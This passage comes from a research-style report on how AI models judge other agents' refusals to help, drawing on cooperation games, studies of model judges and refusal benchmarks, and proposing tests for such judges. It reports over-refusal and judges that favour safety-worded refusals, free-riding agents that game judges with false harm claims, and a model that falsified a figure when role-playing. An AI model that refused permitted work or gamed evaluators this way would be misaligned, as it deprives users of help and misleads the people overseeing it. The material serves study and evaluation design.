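An operator can try to correct a model's rule by adding an instruction. Pires and colleagues tested four one-sentence instructions on four models. One was to consider what the model would have done in the donor's place, another was to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged by the same reasoning, and a third was to consider whether the verdict clearly rewards cooperative behaviour and discourages the opposite. The last was a reminder that the verdict can affect others' later choices and that "our goal is to maximize cooperation". The table shows how often each model then approved refusing a bad recipient.

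| Added instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 53% | 21% | 1% |
| Imagine being the donor | 68% | 84% | 14% | 0% |
| Imagine everyone judging this way | 43% | 47% | 15% | 0% |
| Reward cooperation clearly | 30% | 37% | 15% | 0% |
| Maximise cooperation | 44% | 48% | 15% | 0% |

Asking for maximum cooperation moved all four models towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed most, approving 87% of help for bad recipients, up from 62%, and condemning more than half of the refusals that are justified under simple standing. In the simulations with shared opinions, moving from simple standing towards image scoring reduces cooperation, so the instruction is counterproductive there. The same move would increase cooperation if opinions were private.

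The instruction left out that a refusal can protect cooperation. An operator who puts only the goal in a prompt therefore risks making the model wrongly condemn more refusals. Asking the model to imagine being the donor seems to help only with Phi-4, since the other three models became slightly less forgiving.

Instructions can also make a model misjudge cases it previously judged correctly. Llama 3.1 8B normally approved 85% of help for good recipients, but only 2% when asked to imagine everyone judging as it did.

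### Refusing to contribute to a group

AI agents often work in groups, where one act affects several partners. Wei and colleagues worked out which rules can sustain cooperation in such groups, then tested two models. In their game, each of three players can put 1 into a pool. The game multiplies the total by R and shares it equally. At R = 2, each contribution returns 0.67 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.33 while the other two gain 1.33 between them.

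A player's situation depends on its own standing and on whether two, one or none of its partners are good, which makes six possible situations. An action rule consists of six choices and an assessment rule consists of 12 verdicts, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Wei and colleagues checked them all and, with errors of 2%, found 656 stable and cooperative combinations at R = 2. Only 128 remained at R = 1.1, where contributing brings the group little benefit.

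All 128 follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt", which fixes five of the 12 verdicts. If both partners are good, contributing earns a good label and withholding earns a bad one, whatever the player's standing (four verdicts). If exactly one partner is bad, a good player who withholds stays good (one verdict). Each of the other seven verdicts can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. With two players, the principle reduces to the common core of the leading eight, and it also holds in groups of four.

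A rule has to stop free-riders when they first appear, while they are still rare. If 5% of players are bad, 9.5% of pairs of partners contain exactly one bad player and only 0.25% contain two. Verdicts on refusals when both partners are bad therefore hardly affect anyone's earnings, so excusing only those refusals would do little to stop free-riders, though it may seem more natural.

Under this principle, a justified refusal can hurt an innocent partner. At R = 2, a player that withholds because one partner is bad also deprives the good partner of 0.67. Stability requires observers to excuse this, but that does not make it fair to the good partner.

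Twelve combinations have a tipping point, below which a group cannot regain its good standing. In these, a bad player can regain a good label only by contributing alongside good partners, and in the strictest of them both partners must be good. Two random partners are both good 81% of the time if 90% of players are good, but only 1% of the time if 10% are. At that level, mistakes destroy good labels faster than players can earn them back. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, the tipping point appeared only when wrongly assigned bad labels were more than about 20 times as common as wrongly assigned good ones. Observers who sometimes give good labels too generously can therefore keep a group from getting stuck with bad ones.

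Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge both contributing and withholding in all six situations, 50 times each, between September and December 2025. They called the acts "X" and "Y" to avoid loaded words. In the basic prompt, they described the game, the act and everyone's standing, and asked whether the act was acceptable. In a second prompt, they added the features shared by the leading eight, including that a good player may withhold from a bad one. In a third, they told the models that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding, and that withholding from players in bad standing can be acceptable as a sanction.

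Under the basic prompt, both models came close to image scoring. The two longer prompts made them more likely to approve of withholding help, mainly when both partners were bad. They still excused a good player's refusal to help a bad one in only a minority of runs. The pattern was similar when the prompts used the words "cooperate" and "defect".

Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably. The models do approve of players who help free-riders, but the same verdicts are harsh on players who refuse to help them. The models may also have been protecting the innocent partner, an objection that doesn't apply to the donation game. The 50 runs can't settle whether they were, because they repeat a few wordings at a setting that keeps answers nearly constant.

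The third prompt, from Wei and colleagues, and the instruction to maximise cooperation both named cooperation as the goal. Only the third prompt also stated that a refusal can serve that goal, and only it made models excuse more refusals. The models and games differed, so this comparison is suggestive at best. If it holds, operators should tell models that a refusal can serve cooperation, as well as naming cooperation as the goal.

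Newer models have superseded all 23 models in these two studies. Pires and colleagues' 21 models date from February 2025 or earlier, and neither study includes a model released in 2026. The drift towards simple standing is a poor guide to current models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are newer than all 21, but under the basic prompt they came close to image scoring, as Phi-3.5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were playing a different game.

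### Model judges and refusals to users

All requests in these games are harmless. Refusals of possibly harmful requests are common in chatbot conversations, and developers already use models to grade such answers. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' preferences with those of two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. It used 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where a user sends one prompt to two models and picks the better answer or declares a tie. A trained classifier, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, separated ethical refusals ("this may cause harm") from technical ones ("I lack real-time data"). The table shows how often each kind of answer won and lost.

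| Answer | Users: won / lost | GPT-4o: won / lost | Llama 3 70B: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% / 33% | 46% / 44% | 50% / 47% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% / 51% | 31% / 50% | 27% / 58% |
| Technical refusal | 16% / 46% | 27% / 59% | 24% / 66% |

GPT-4o preferred ethical refusals almost four times as often as users did. Ethical refusals still lost about equally often with both, because GPT-4o declared fewer ties. The ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison because it leaves out ties, and it was still higher for the models, at 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Llama, compared with 0.16 for users. For technical refusals, the ratios were much closer, at 0.45, 0.37 and 0.35 respectively.

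Pasch also controlled for the length of the answers, how closely they matched the prompt, and whether the competing answer was a refusal. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o judged and 23 when Llama judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively. Users therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models did the opposite.

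Pasch suspects that safety training teaches models to value such refusals, but the data aren't enough to test that. They also don't show whether the users or the model judges were right, because nobody recorded which requests were harmful. Each user had written the request that the model turned down, while the model judges were bystanders. People judging someone else's request might have agreed with GPT-4o more often.

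If agents judge one another as these models did, an agent that refuses would do better to claim the request was harmful than to admit it was unable to help. A free-rider could exploit this with one sentence about safety. Newer models have replaced both judges, but the possibility is worth testing in any model an operator wants to use as a judge.

Newer judges can at least recognise a refusal and classify the reason given. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the reasons in 3,200 responses, its labels showed moderate to high agreement with human labels. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which studies models that refuse to help users get around unjust or absurd rules, reports almost perfect agreement between a model judge and two human reviewers on whether an answer was a refusal. But the judge found harm more often than the reviewers did, and an observer with this bias will excuse some unjustified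 refusals. The judge's findings of no harm are more useful, because the reviewers' consensus matched all of them in the sample.

A judge can also rank people correctly while misreading their motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and 867 people about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the physician's character as people did, but saw the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Misreading motives would be a more serious error in judging a refusal, where motive matters even more.

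### From a verdict to an action

A model's judgment of a one-paragraph scenario is weak evidence of how it will treat another agent. In the scenario, the model is told the recipient's standing as a fact, chooses between two answers and has nothing at stake. A working agent has to find the recipient's record, decide whether to trust it, and then either give up something of its own or refuse to help.

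*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how often models act against their own verdicts. Its 248 scenarios pressure a character to do something wrong, for instance through a bonus or loyalty to friends. Each model judged in one conversation what the character should do, and in another it played the character and chose from the same options. In one scenario, a hospital clerk can report the true average waiting time of 38 minutes or enter 29 and save three jobs, including the clerk's own. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged it right to report the true figure, but when playing the clerk it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

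That model acted against its verdict in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, more often than it did in versions without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap, but the test detected none in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both are among the 21 models that Pires and colleagues tested, so a verdict may predict Qwen's conduct better than Llama's. Another developer trained Tulu 3 from the same starting point as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it showed no gap, so the difference between those two models comes from later training.

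The models could reason before they judged, but had to choose an action immediately, by answering with a single letter. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 first reasoned about the stakes, their actions moved closer to their verdicts. A drawback is that reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards following a written rule even when the rule harmed an absent third party. An agent told to share records with every approved partner might likewise decide, after reasoning, to hand over the home addresses.

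These models are small, and none of the scenarios involved judging a peer's refusal. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that the gap between models' judgement and conduct widens sharply once they act as autonomous agents.

The gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues are closer to the case of interest, because agents there judged others and also decided whom to help. When an ordinary agent refused, chat models mostly commented neutrally, while reasoning models mostly criticised it. Reasoning models criticised the agent that refused everybody in 92% of their messages about it. Agents also helped this constant refuser less often than they helped one another, in 0% to 31% of donation-game encounters compared with 60% to 100%, depending on the model.

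A model that acts on a bad reputation in one game may ignore it in another. In a second game without direct repayment, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat helped an agent that always refused to help 100% of the time, but helped ordinary agents only 68% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped the constant refuser 50% of the time and ordinary agents 23% of the time.

Other experiments suggest that models can cooperate too much or too little. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found that small instruction-tuned models often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, while reasoning models tended to pursue immediate gains. Reminding several of the reasoning models to consider their total payoff made them reciprocate more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. This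 contrasts with the near-universal approval of helpers in Pires and colleagues' study but doesn't contradict it, because praising a helper requires no sacrifice from the judge and a one-shot game offers no later reward for helping.

Models also seem poor at turning disapproval into useful sanctions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a game in which members of a group could pay to punish one another. Across 11 models, contributions fell furthest in the groups that spent most on punishment and stayed level in the two that never punished. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), model agents in a similar game punished the wrong members. The models that did this most were already doing it in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so revenge can't explain it. Refusing to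 help is a milder sanction than paying to punish, but it fails in the same way if an agent refuses the wrong partner.

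## Training agents to judge refusals, and testing them

An extra sentence in a prompt can make a model's verdicts worse, so a developer may prefer to train the model to judge refusals. Most of the relevant research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that are rewarded. The agents in these studies are lookup tables or small neural networks that start without any concept of refusal.

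### Two things to learn at once

A reinforcement learner sees only a label on each agent, say 0 or 1, and has to learn how to act on it. It may also have to learn which label to give others. Neither skill is much use without the other, because labels help only if agents both assign them sensibly and act on them. If every agent refuses every request, no single agent gains by changing how it assigns labels or how it acts on them.

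Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two problems separately. Ten agents met in random pairs, and each chose whether to help its partner. At first a central authority assigned every label by stern judging, so the agents only had to learn how to act. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation.

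When help was worth five times what the helper gave up, the agents mostly learned to refuse everybody and did hardly better than under a useless rule that labelled everyone bad. Even at a ratio of ten, they reached only about 40% cooperation. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation at a ratio of five.

Stern judging makes cooperation stable once it exists, but universal refusal is also stable. Early in training, agents act almost at random, so being labeled good brings an agent little help, while refusing to help others gives it a higher immediate reward. By the time labels could be useful, the agents have learned to ignore them.

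Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. They first planted agents that never learn and that help those labelled good and refuse everyone else. When these made up 20% of the population, the rest learned to do the same. The second remedy, "introspection", added to each agent's reward the payoff it would get from meeting a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, partly because the labels have no built-in meaning, so some agents learned to help those labelled 1 and others those labelled 0. With both remedies together, planted agents making up 5% of the population were enough for 90% cooperation.

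The agents then also had to learn to assign labels. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labelled both participants and received nothing for it. Without help, cooperation never appeared. Planting discriminators in half the population produced only 30% cooperation among the learners, but adding introspection raised this to 80%.

In the most successful version, the agents settled on image scoring 75% of the time. They learned to cooperate, but with a rule that counts refusing to help a known defector as defection. In this population, an agent's last act was a good enough guide to its character that training did not push the judges to consider whom it had refused.

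### Learning to act under a fixed rule

Stern judging did much better in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024). Again, the researchers set the assessment rule and agents learned only how to act. The 50 agents formed a majority group of 45 and a minority group of 5. Observers could judge interactions within a group by one rule and interactions between groups by another, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combined rules. Smit and Santos first calculated which of these could keep cooperation stable, then had Q-learners play under the promising ones. Help was worth ten times as much to the recipient as what the helper gave up.

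Under some of these rules, the learners did much worse than the theory predicts, either cooperating less or leaving one group earning much less than the other. They did almost as well as predicted under stern judging and its close variants, and Smit and Santos conclude that learners need a strict rule. In the earlier worked example, a donor that helps a bad recipient instead of refusing ends up 3.7 worse off under stern judging but only 1 worse off under simple standing, which suggests that the strict rule works better because it gives learners a much clearer signal. However, all observers in this study shared the same opinions, and disagreement between observers harms stern judging more than any other rule.

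It isn't clear why learners failed under stern judging in 2021 and succeeded in 2024. The later study used more agents and a game in which only one side of each pair could help. It also had each recipient treat a gift as the result of its own latest act as a donor. This builds in much of what a learner would otherwise have to discover, that others help it now because of its past conduct. When the benefit of receiving help was lower, cooperation under stern judging again depended on some agents starting out as discriminators.

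In one theoretical result, cooperation stayed high even when observers judged dealings with outsiders by image scoring, as long as they used simple standing or stern judging within their own group. An agent that deals with other organisations and can't find out an outsider's standing might therefore be able to use image scoring, the cruder rule, for those dealings without causing cooperation to collapse, although it would still judge some agents unfairly.

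Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out mathematically when learners will keep cooperating. Under all of the leading eight rules, if agents can always see a recipient's standing, the condition is

γ > c/b

where γ is again the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later. With b = 3 and c = 1, it must value that payoff at more than a third of a payoff now. In their simulations, agents that began by refusing everybody could reach cooperation under each of the eight rules. The failure in 2021 was therefore not inevitable.

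Geng and colleagues show that learning agents escape universal refusal more easily when they update after only a few encounters, because their estimates of which actions are rewarded are noisier. They show this most directly in a simpler game without reputations.

They also report that discriminators are stable under image scoring if γq > c/b, where q is the chance of seeing the recipient's standing. But the agents in that analysis always refused bad recipients and learned only how to treat good ones. The analysis therefore leaves out the reason image scoring fails, which is that a donor does better by helping bad recipients too.

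### Learning what others condemn

If nobody can write down the right rule, an agent might learn it by watching what others punish. Two DeepMind studies use this approach in small video-game worlds where agents gather food and can punish one another by firing a beam.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents ate berries, and one of the 24 kinds was poisonous. The poison cut the reward from each later berry from 4 to 1, but only after 100 time steps, so agents struggled to work out which berry had caused the loss. In some populations, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour. Punishing an agent marked in this way earned the punisher a net 15 points, while punishing any other agent lost it 20. The punished agent lost 35 points either way.

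The taboo helped agents avoid the poison. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made them learn faster and more reliably to punish offenders and obey the rules. Köster and colleagues had expected this, because more offences give agents more practice. An agent learning to judge refusals may also need extra practice, since defections become rare in a cooperative population. But a rule against harmless conduct should not be left in place, so it would be better to train the agent on made-up cases than to add such a rule.

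The rewards also set a standard of proof. Punishing a guilty target earns 15 and punishing an innocent one loses 20, so a punisher gains on average only when the target is more than about 57% likely to be guilty. A developer could raise that threshold by increasing the penalty for punishing the innocent. However, these agents could see from the colour change who was guilty, so they never had to judge anything as ambiguous as a refusal.

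In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed that help. Each agent trained a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish what it sees. The classifier learned from every occasion when any agent could have punished another, whether or not it did. Agents received a small bonus for punishing when their classifier predicted that the group would, and a larger penalty for punishing when it predicted that the group wouldn't.

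Groups of such agents coordinated better and earned more in both worlds tested. In one, every agent gained if most of the field grew berries of a single colour. Half the agents preferred red and half green, yet some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early punishments happened to favour it. A judge trained this way learns to condemn what its group condemns, whether or not the group is right. In the group that attacked Hugging Face, a judge might have learned to condemn the agents that stayed out of the attack.

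The early gains faded unless the classifier stopped learning at a fixed point. Vinitsky and colleagues aren't sure why, but one possibility is that once punishment has suppressed an offence, the classifier gets no more examples and forgets it. A judge that keeps learning in a cooperative population could lose its ability to recognise defection in the same way. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did worse, though still better than ordinary learners.

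The method assumes that observers approve whenever they could punish but don't. This is risky with refusals, because many observers never look into the reasons. A judge trained to treat the lack of punishment as approval would learn to excuse refusals that nobody had examined.

### Learning to judge from rewards

Newer methods let agents learn both how to act and how to judge, without being given a rule. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours that rated it. Their method, LR2, scales an agent's reward up or down according to the ratings it receives, and each agent learns to give ratings that make its neighbours treat it better. LR2 is unrelated to RepuNet, whose first author is also called Ren.

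In a difficult version of the game, LR2 agents cooperated 98% of the time. Agents that could see ratings but whose rewards did not depend on them never cooperated. Defectors ended up with ratings below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cooperators with about 0.75 or more. A mild incentive to agree with other raters worked best, but a strong one could reduce cooperation.

These ratings separate helpers from refusers very well, but they can't show whether the agents learned to excuse a justified refusal. An LR2 agent makes one choice per round and applies it to all four neighbours. It can't turn away a defector without also turning away the other three, so situations where such an excuse would matter never arise.

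Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, object that LR2 punishes the wrong agents. LR2 scales an agent's reward by its reputation, so an agent in good standing loses more when it helps a defector. Their method, COOPER, does not change the rewards. Agents learn how to combine neighbours' opinions with direct experience, how to update their opinions after an encounter, and how to act on them. Besides the rewards, training uses only a term that pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours' opinions.

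Ten COOPER agents learned to cooperate with one another from scratch in several kinds of network. They cooperated noticeably less when they couldn't use gossip, and never learned to cooperate without direct experience. Their habits were very different from the leading eight, under which an agent generally helps a partner that helped last time. In a fully connected network, the COOPER agents tended to refuse partners they had previously helped and to help those they had previously refused.

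Song and colleagues see this as flexibility. It also means that high cooperation is weak evidence of how agents judge. A COOPER agent forms its own opinion of a partner from its last two encounters with that partner, and has no direct record of whom else the partner refused or why.

Work by Lin and colleagues shows a deeper problem with rewarding judges through their own earnings. Their learner joins a population whose rules are already fixed, fits a model of each other agent from that agent's public behaviour, and uses these models to predict how its own acts and ratings will later affect it. Where the best policy depended on reputations, standard methods learned to act the same way regardless of reputation. Their learner earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought.

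That was when the same agents could meet repeatedly. When each pair met only once in each role, earnings fell to 79%. The learner still chose carefully whom to help, but it gave every donor the same rating. The training signal for its ratings was five times weaker, because a rating now affected the learner's later income only through a long chain of other agents.

The most rewarding ratings weren't necessarily accurate either. Some partners in these experiments gave more when their own reputation was high, so the learner gained by inflating that reputation. A judge that learns from its own gains may therefore learn to overrate useful partners. Developers who want accurate verdicts probably have to reward accuracy itself, as in Köster's berry world.

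### Three ways to train a language model

None of these learners was a language model, and none of the studies discussed so far trains a language model to judge another agent's refusal. Pires et al. and Wei et al. tested models that were already trained, and the agents in ALIGN changed only through their prompts and memories. The claims about training that follow are inferences from related results.

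The most direct method is to show the model many refusals with the correct verdicts. People are an awkward source of verdicts because many regard a justified refusal as neither good nor bad. A simulation is a better source because its designer decides why each agent refuses and so knows the correct verdict.

A model trained on examples may learn a shortcut. Suppose 90% of the justified refusals in a balanced training set mention harm, and 10% of the defections do. A model that excuses every refusal mentioning harm and condemns all others is 90% accurate without checking any of the requests. Once free-riders learn to mention harm, the model will excuse all of them. The remedy is to include pairs of training cases in which the refuser gives the same reason, truthfully in one case and falsely in the other.

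Alternatively, the developer can write down principles and train the model to apply them, for instance by having it revise its verdicts to fit the principles and then training it on the revisions. One principle might be that a refuser's claim is not evidence of its own truth, and another that a refusal should be judged by what the refuser could have known. People can read and criticise the principles, which can also cover cases that nobody thought to put in the examples.

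Principles fail if they state a goal without explaining how refusals serve it. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, and training on that instruction could make the shift permanent. A model may also quote a principle correctly and still apply it to the wrong facts. For example, a judge may know that it should excuse the refusal of harmful requests but be unable to tell which requests are harmful.

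The third method is to put the model into a simulated population and reward it for the results. What it learns depends on which results are rewarded. If the reward is the amount of cooperation, the model can do well by approving all help, including help with stealing home addresses, so the reward must also account for losses to third parties. If the reward is the model's own income, the model may end up rating everyone alike, as Lin's learner did.

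A simulated population may be more useful as a source of examples than of rewards. It can supply as many labelled refusals as the developer needs, including new excuses that free-riders discover during the simulation. But simulated free-riders may write differently from real ones, and a model could learn to recognise the simulated style.

### A matched test

However the model is trained, the developer needs to know what its verdicts depend on. The simplest way to find out is to keep the wording of the refusal fixed and change one fact around it at a time. The warehouse agent always answers, "I won't send those records," while five facts vary.

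| What changes | Versions | What it should do to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's standing | Good or bad | Bad standing excuses the refusal |
| Request | Harmless or harmful | Harm excuses the refusal |
| Refuser's ability | Able or unable to help | Inability excuses the refusal |
| Stated reason | True, false or absent | Nothing, if the facts are confirmed |
| Reporter | Requester, refuser or bystander | Nothing, if the facts are confirmed |

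The last column follows the content-based rule from the section on harmful requests, with inability added as an excuse. Another rule would need a different answer key. Under image scoring, for example, every one of these refusals would count as bad. Anyone who prefers another rule should write the answer key before seeing any verdicts.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 versions of each story. A refusal is defection only if the requester is in good standing, the request is harmless and the refuser is able to help. Only 9 of the 72 versions meet all three conditions, so a judge that excused every refusal would score 87.5%. To prevent this, the test needs about seven times as many stories for that combination as for each of the others.

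An agent may refuse a harmful request but give a false reason, such as being out of capacity, perhaps because it isn't allowed to discuss the real one. The refusal is still justified, even if the lie is not. The test should therefore have separate questions about whether the refusal was justified and whether the refuser was honest.

In a second set of stories, the judge sees only what the reporter and the refuser say, not the facts. The right answer is then often a probability, which the tester can calculate as in the first worked example. The judge should become more suspicious of the refuser if a reliable record shows that the request was harmless, but not if the requester merely says so and would have said so even if it were harmful.

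Four measurements follow from the design:

- The false condemnation rate is the share of justified refusals that the judge counts as defection.
- The false excuse rate is the share of defections that it counts as justified.
- Consistency is how often the verdict stays the same when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as a name, the wording, or the reporter of a confirmed fact.
- Follow-through is how much less often the judge helps agents it has condemned than agents it has excused.

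Consistency means little unless the judge's verdicts also change when a relevant fact changes, since a judge that condemns every refuser is consistent too. Testing follow-through requires a separate conversation in which the refuser asks the judge for help and the judge has something to give up. In the same conversation, the model may simply try to match the verdict it has just written.

Some models will decline to judge, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often did when Pires and colleagues tested them. Testers should report how often this happens in each version of the test. If a model declines mainly when the refused request was harmful, leaving those cases out would hide how it treats the refusals that matter most.

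### Two judges with the same accuracy

Two judges can have the same accuracy but make very different errors. Suppose a test contains 100 justified refusals and 100 defections. A strict judge wrongly condemns 28 of the refusals and wrongly excuses 2 of the defections, while a lenient judge wrongly condemns 2 and wrongly excuses 28. Each gets 170 of the 200 cases right, so both are 85% accurate.

Now suppose that each of them judges 1,000 refusals in actual use, and that its two error rates stay the same.

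| Share of refusals that are defections | Judge | False condemnations | False excuses | Accuracy | Condemned agents that did defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Strict | 140 | 10 | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | Lenient | 10 | 140 | 85% | 97% |
| 20% | Strict | 224 | 4 | 77% | 47% |
| 20% | Lenient | 16 | 56 | 93% | 90% |
| 5% | Strict | 266 | 1 | 73% | 16% |
| 5% | Lenient | 19 | 14 | 97% | 65% |

When 50 of 1,000 refusals (5%) are defections, the strict judge labels 315 agents as defectors, but 266 of them had a good reason to refuse. The lenient judge labels 55 as defectors and is right about 36 of them. It misses 14 of the 50 defectors, while the strict judge misses one.

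Which judge is better also depends on how much damage each error does. If d is the share of refusals that are defections, the strict judge does less damage overall only when

damage from a false excuse / damage from a false condemnation > (1 − d)/d

The threshold is 1 at 50%, 4 at 20%, and 19 at 5%. At 5%, the strict judge is the better choice only if a false excuse does more than 19 times as much damage.

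The choice of judge depends on the share of refusals that are defections, which can be very different from the share of free-riders in the population. In the first worked example, free-riders made up 10% of agents but refused far more often than the others, so about 59% of refusals were defections. In that case, the strict judge is better if the two errors do equal damage. For an agent that receives harmful requests half the time, only about 10% of refusals are defections, and the lenient judge is better unless a false excuse does about nine times as much damage as a false accusation. The same population may therefore need different judges for different agents, or one judge that takes the refuser's situation into account.

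A test of this size gives only rough error rates. With 100 justified refusals, a measured error rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Rewriting one story in 50 ways doesn't help much, because a model that gets one version wrong will probably get most of the others wrong.

### Letting the verdicts back into play

In a matched test, nobody reacts to the verdicts. In use, agents learn what the judge accepts. A population test lets this happen by running the donation game with the model as the judge:

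1. Agents ask one another for help, and some of the requests would harm third parties.
2. Each donor helps or refuses, and may state a reason.
3. The judge reads the record and gives the donor a new standing.
4. Later donors use that standing to decide whom to help.
5. From time to time, agents copy the strategies of those that earn more.

The population should include discriminators, unconditional helpers, malicious requesters, and free-riders that invent excuses. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip system, recipients report what donors did. A tester could add messages in which donors explain their refusals.

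If b = 3, c = 1, an agent has a 0.9 chance of next needing help from a discriminator, and the judge approves every act of help, then an agent that helps gains 1.7 on average. A free-rider whose excuse the judge accepts with probability x gains 2.7x, so making excuses is better than helping if x is above 63%. The lenient judge seems safe because it accepts only 28% of defections, which gives free-riders 0.76 on average.

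But the average false excuse rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of excuse. Suppose that 20 of the 100 defectors in the matched test claimed that the request was harmful, and the judge believed 16 of them. The other 80 gave different reasons or none, and the judge excused 12, for a total of 28. A free-rider that always claims harm succeeds 80% of the time and gets 2.16, which is more than a helper gets. As others copy it, the false excuse rate climbs from 28% towards 80%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

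False condemnations can have a similar effect on honest agents. The strict judge condemns 28% of justified refusals, so an agent that refuses for good reason gets 1.94 on average, slightly more than the 1.7 it would get from helping. But if the errors fall mainly on agents that can't reveal their reasons, and the judge condemns more than 37% of their justified refusals, those agents will do better by giving in to harmful requests.

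The tester should record how often agents fulfill harmless requests, how often they fulfill harmful ones, and whether honest refusers earn higher rewards than free-riders. The overall cooperation rate isn't enough, because agents may cooperate even without a judge. Geng and colleagues found that learners can settle into mostly helping in a game without reputations, where refusing always earns a higher reward, because they start out optimistic and explore too little to learn that refusing is better. With b = 3 and c = 1, this can happen if they try a random action less than about 42% of the time. The tester can check for this by shuffling the agents' standings at random. If the cooperation rate doesn't change, the judge wasn't responsible for it.

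The test should also start from different conditions, including one in which most agents are in bad standing, since under some of the group rules that Wei and colleagues examined, the group never recovers from that state. It should run once with shared standings and once with private ones, because the model that does best in one setting may do worst in the other.

### What refusal benchmarks can contribute

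Several well-known benchmarks measure whether a model itself refuses the right requests, rather than whether it can judge another agent's refusal. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, does the same on a larger scale, with about 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't. CoCoNot, also from 2024, adds requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out for reasons other than safety, such as those that rest on a false assumption or require something the model can't do.

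In all three benchmarks, the model under test receives a request and either complies or doesn't. It doesn't have to assess another agent's motives. The requester has no track record, nobody reports the exchange second-hand, and the model gives up nothing by helping. When these benchmarks use a second model for grading, it mainly checks whether an answer is a refusal.

A model could score perfectly on XSTest and still be a poor judge of other agents' refusals. It might explain how to end a Python process and refuse every unsafe prompt, but condemn another agent for refusing a harmful request because the requester had a good reputation, or excuse any refusal that mentions safety. A model that refuses too much may still recognise when other agents do the same.

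The prompts are worth reusing. XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts provide the contrast between harmless and harmful requests that the matched test needs. A tester can attach the same refusal to both, add a requester with a record and a refuser with known abilities, and ask for a verdict. CoCoNot supplies requests that an agent can't meet, and OR-Bench supplies many borderline ones. For realistic wording, the tester can use the refusals that Li and colleagues collected from 16 models and sorted by stated reason, though all of them were responses to harmful prompts. The tester would have to get defections from agents set up to free-ride.

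The older prompts have been public for years and may be in current models' training data, so a tester should rewrite them. The tester could also give the same model each prompt twice, once as a direct request and once as a request that another agent refused. This would show whether models that refuse too often are also too lenient towards other agents that do the same.
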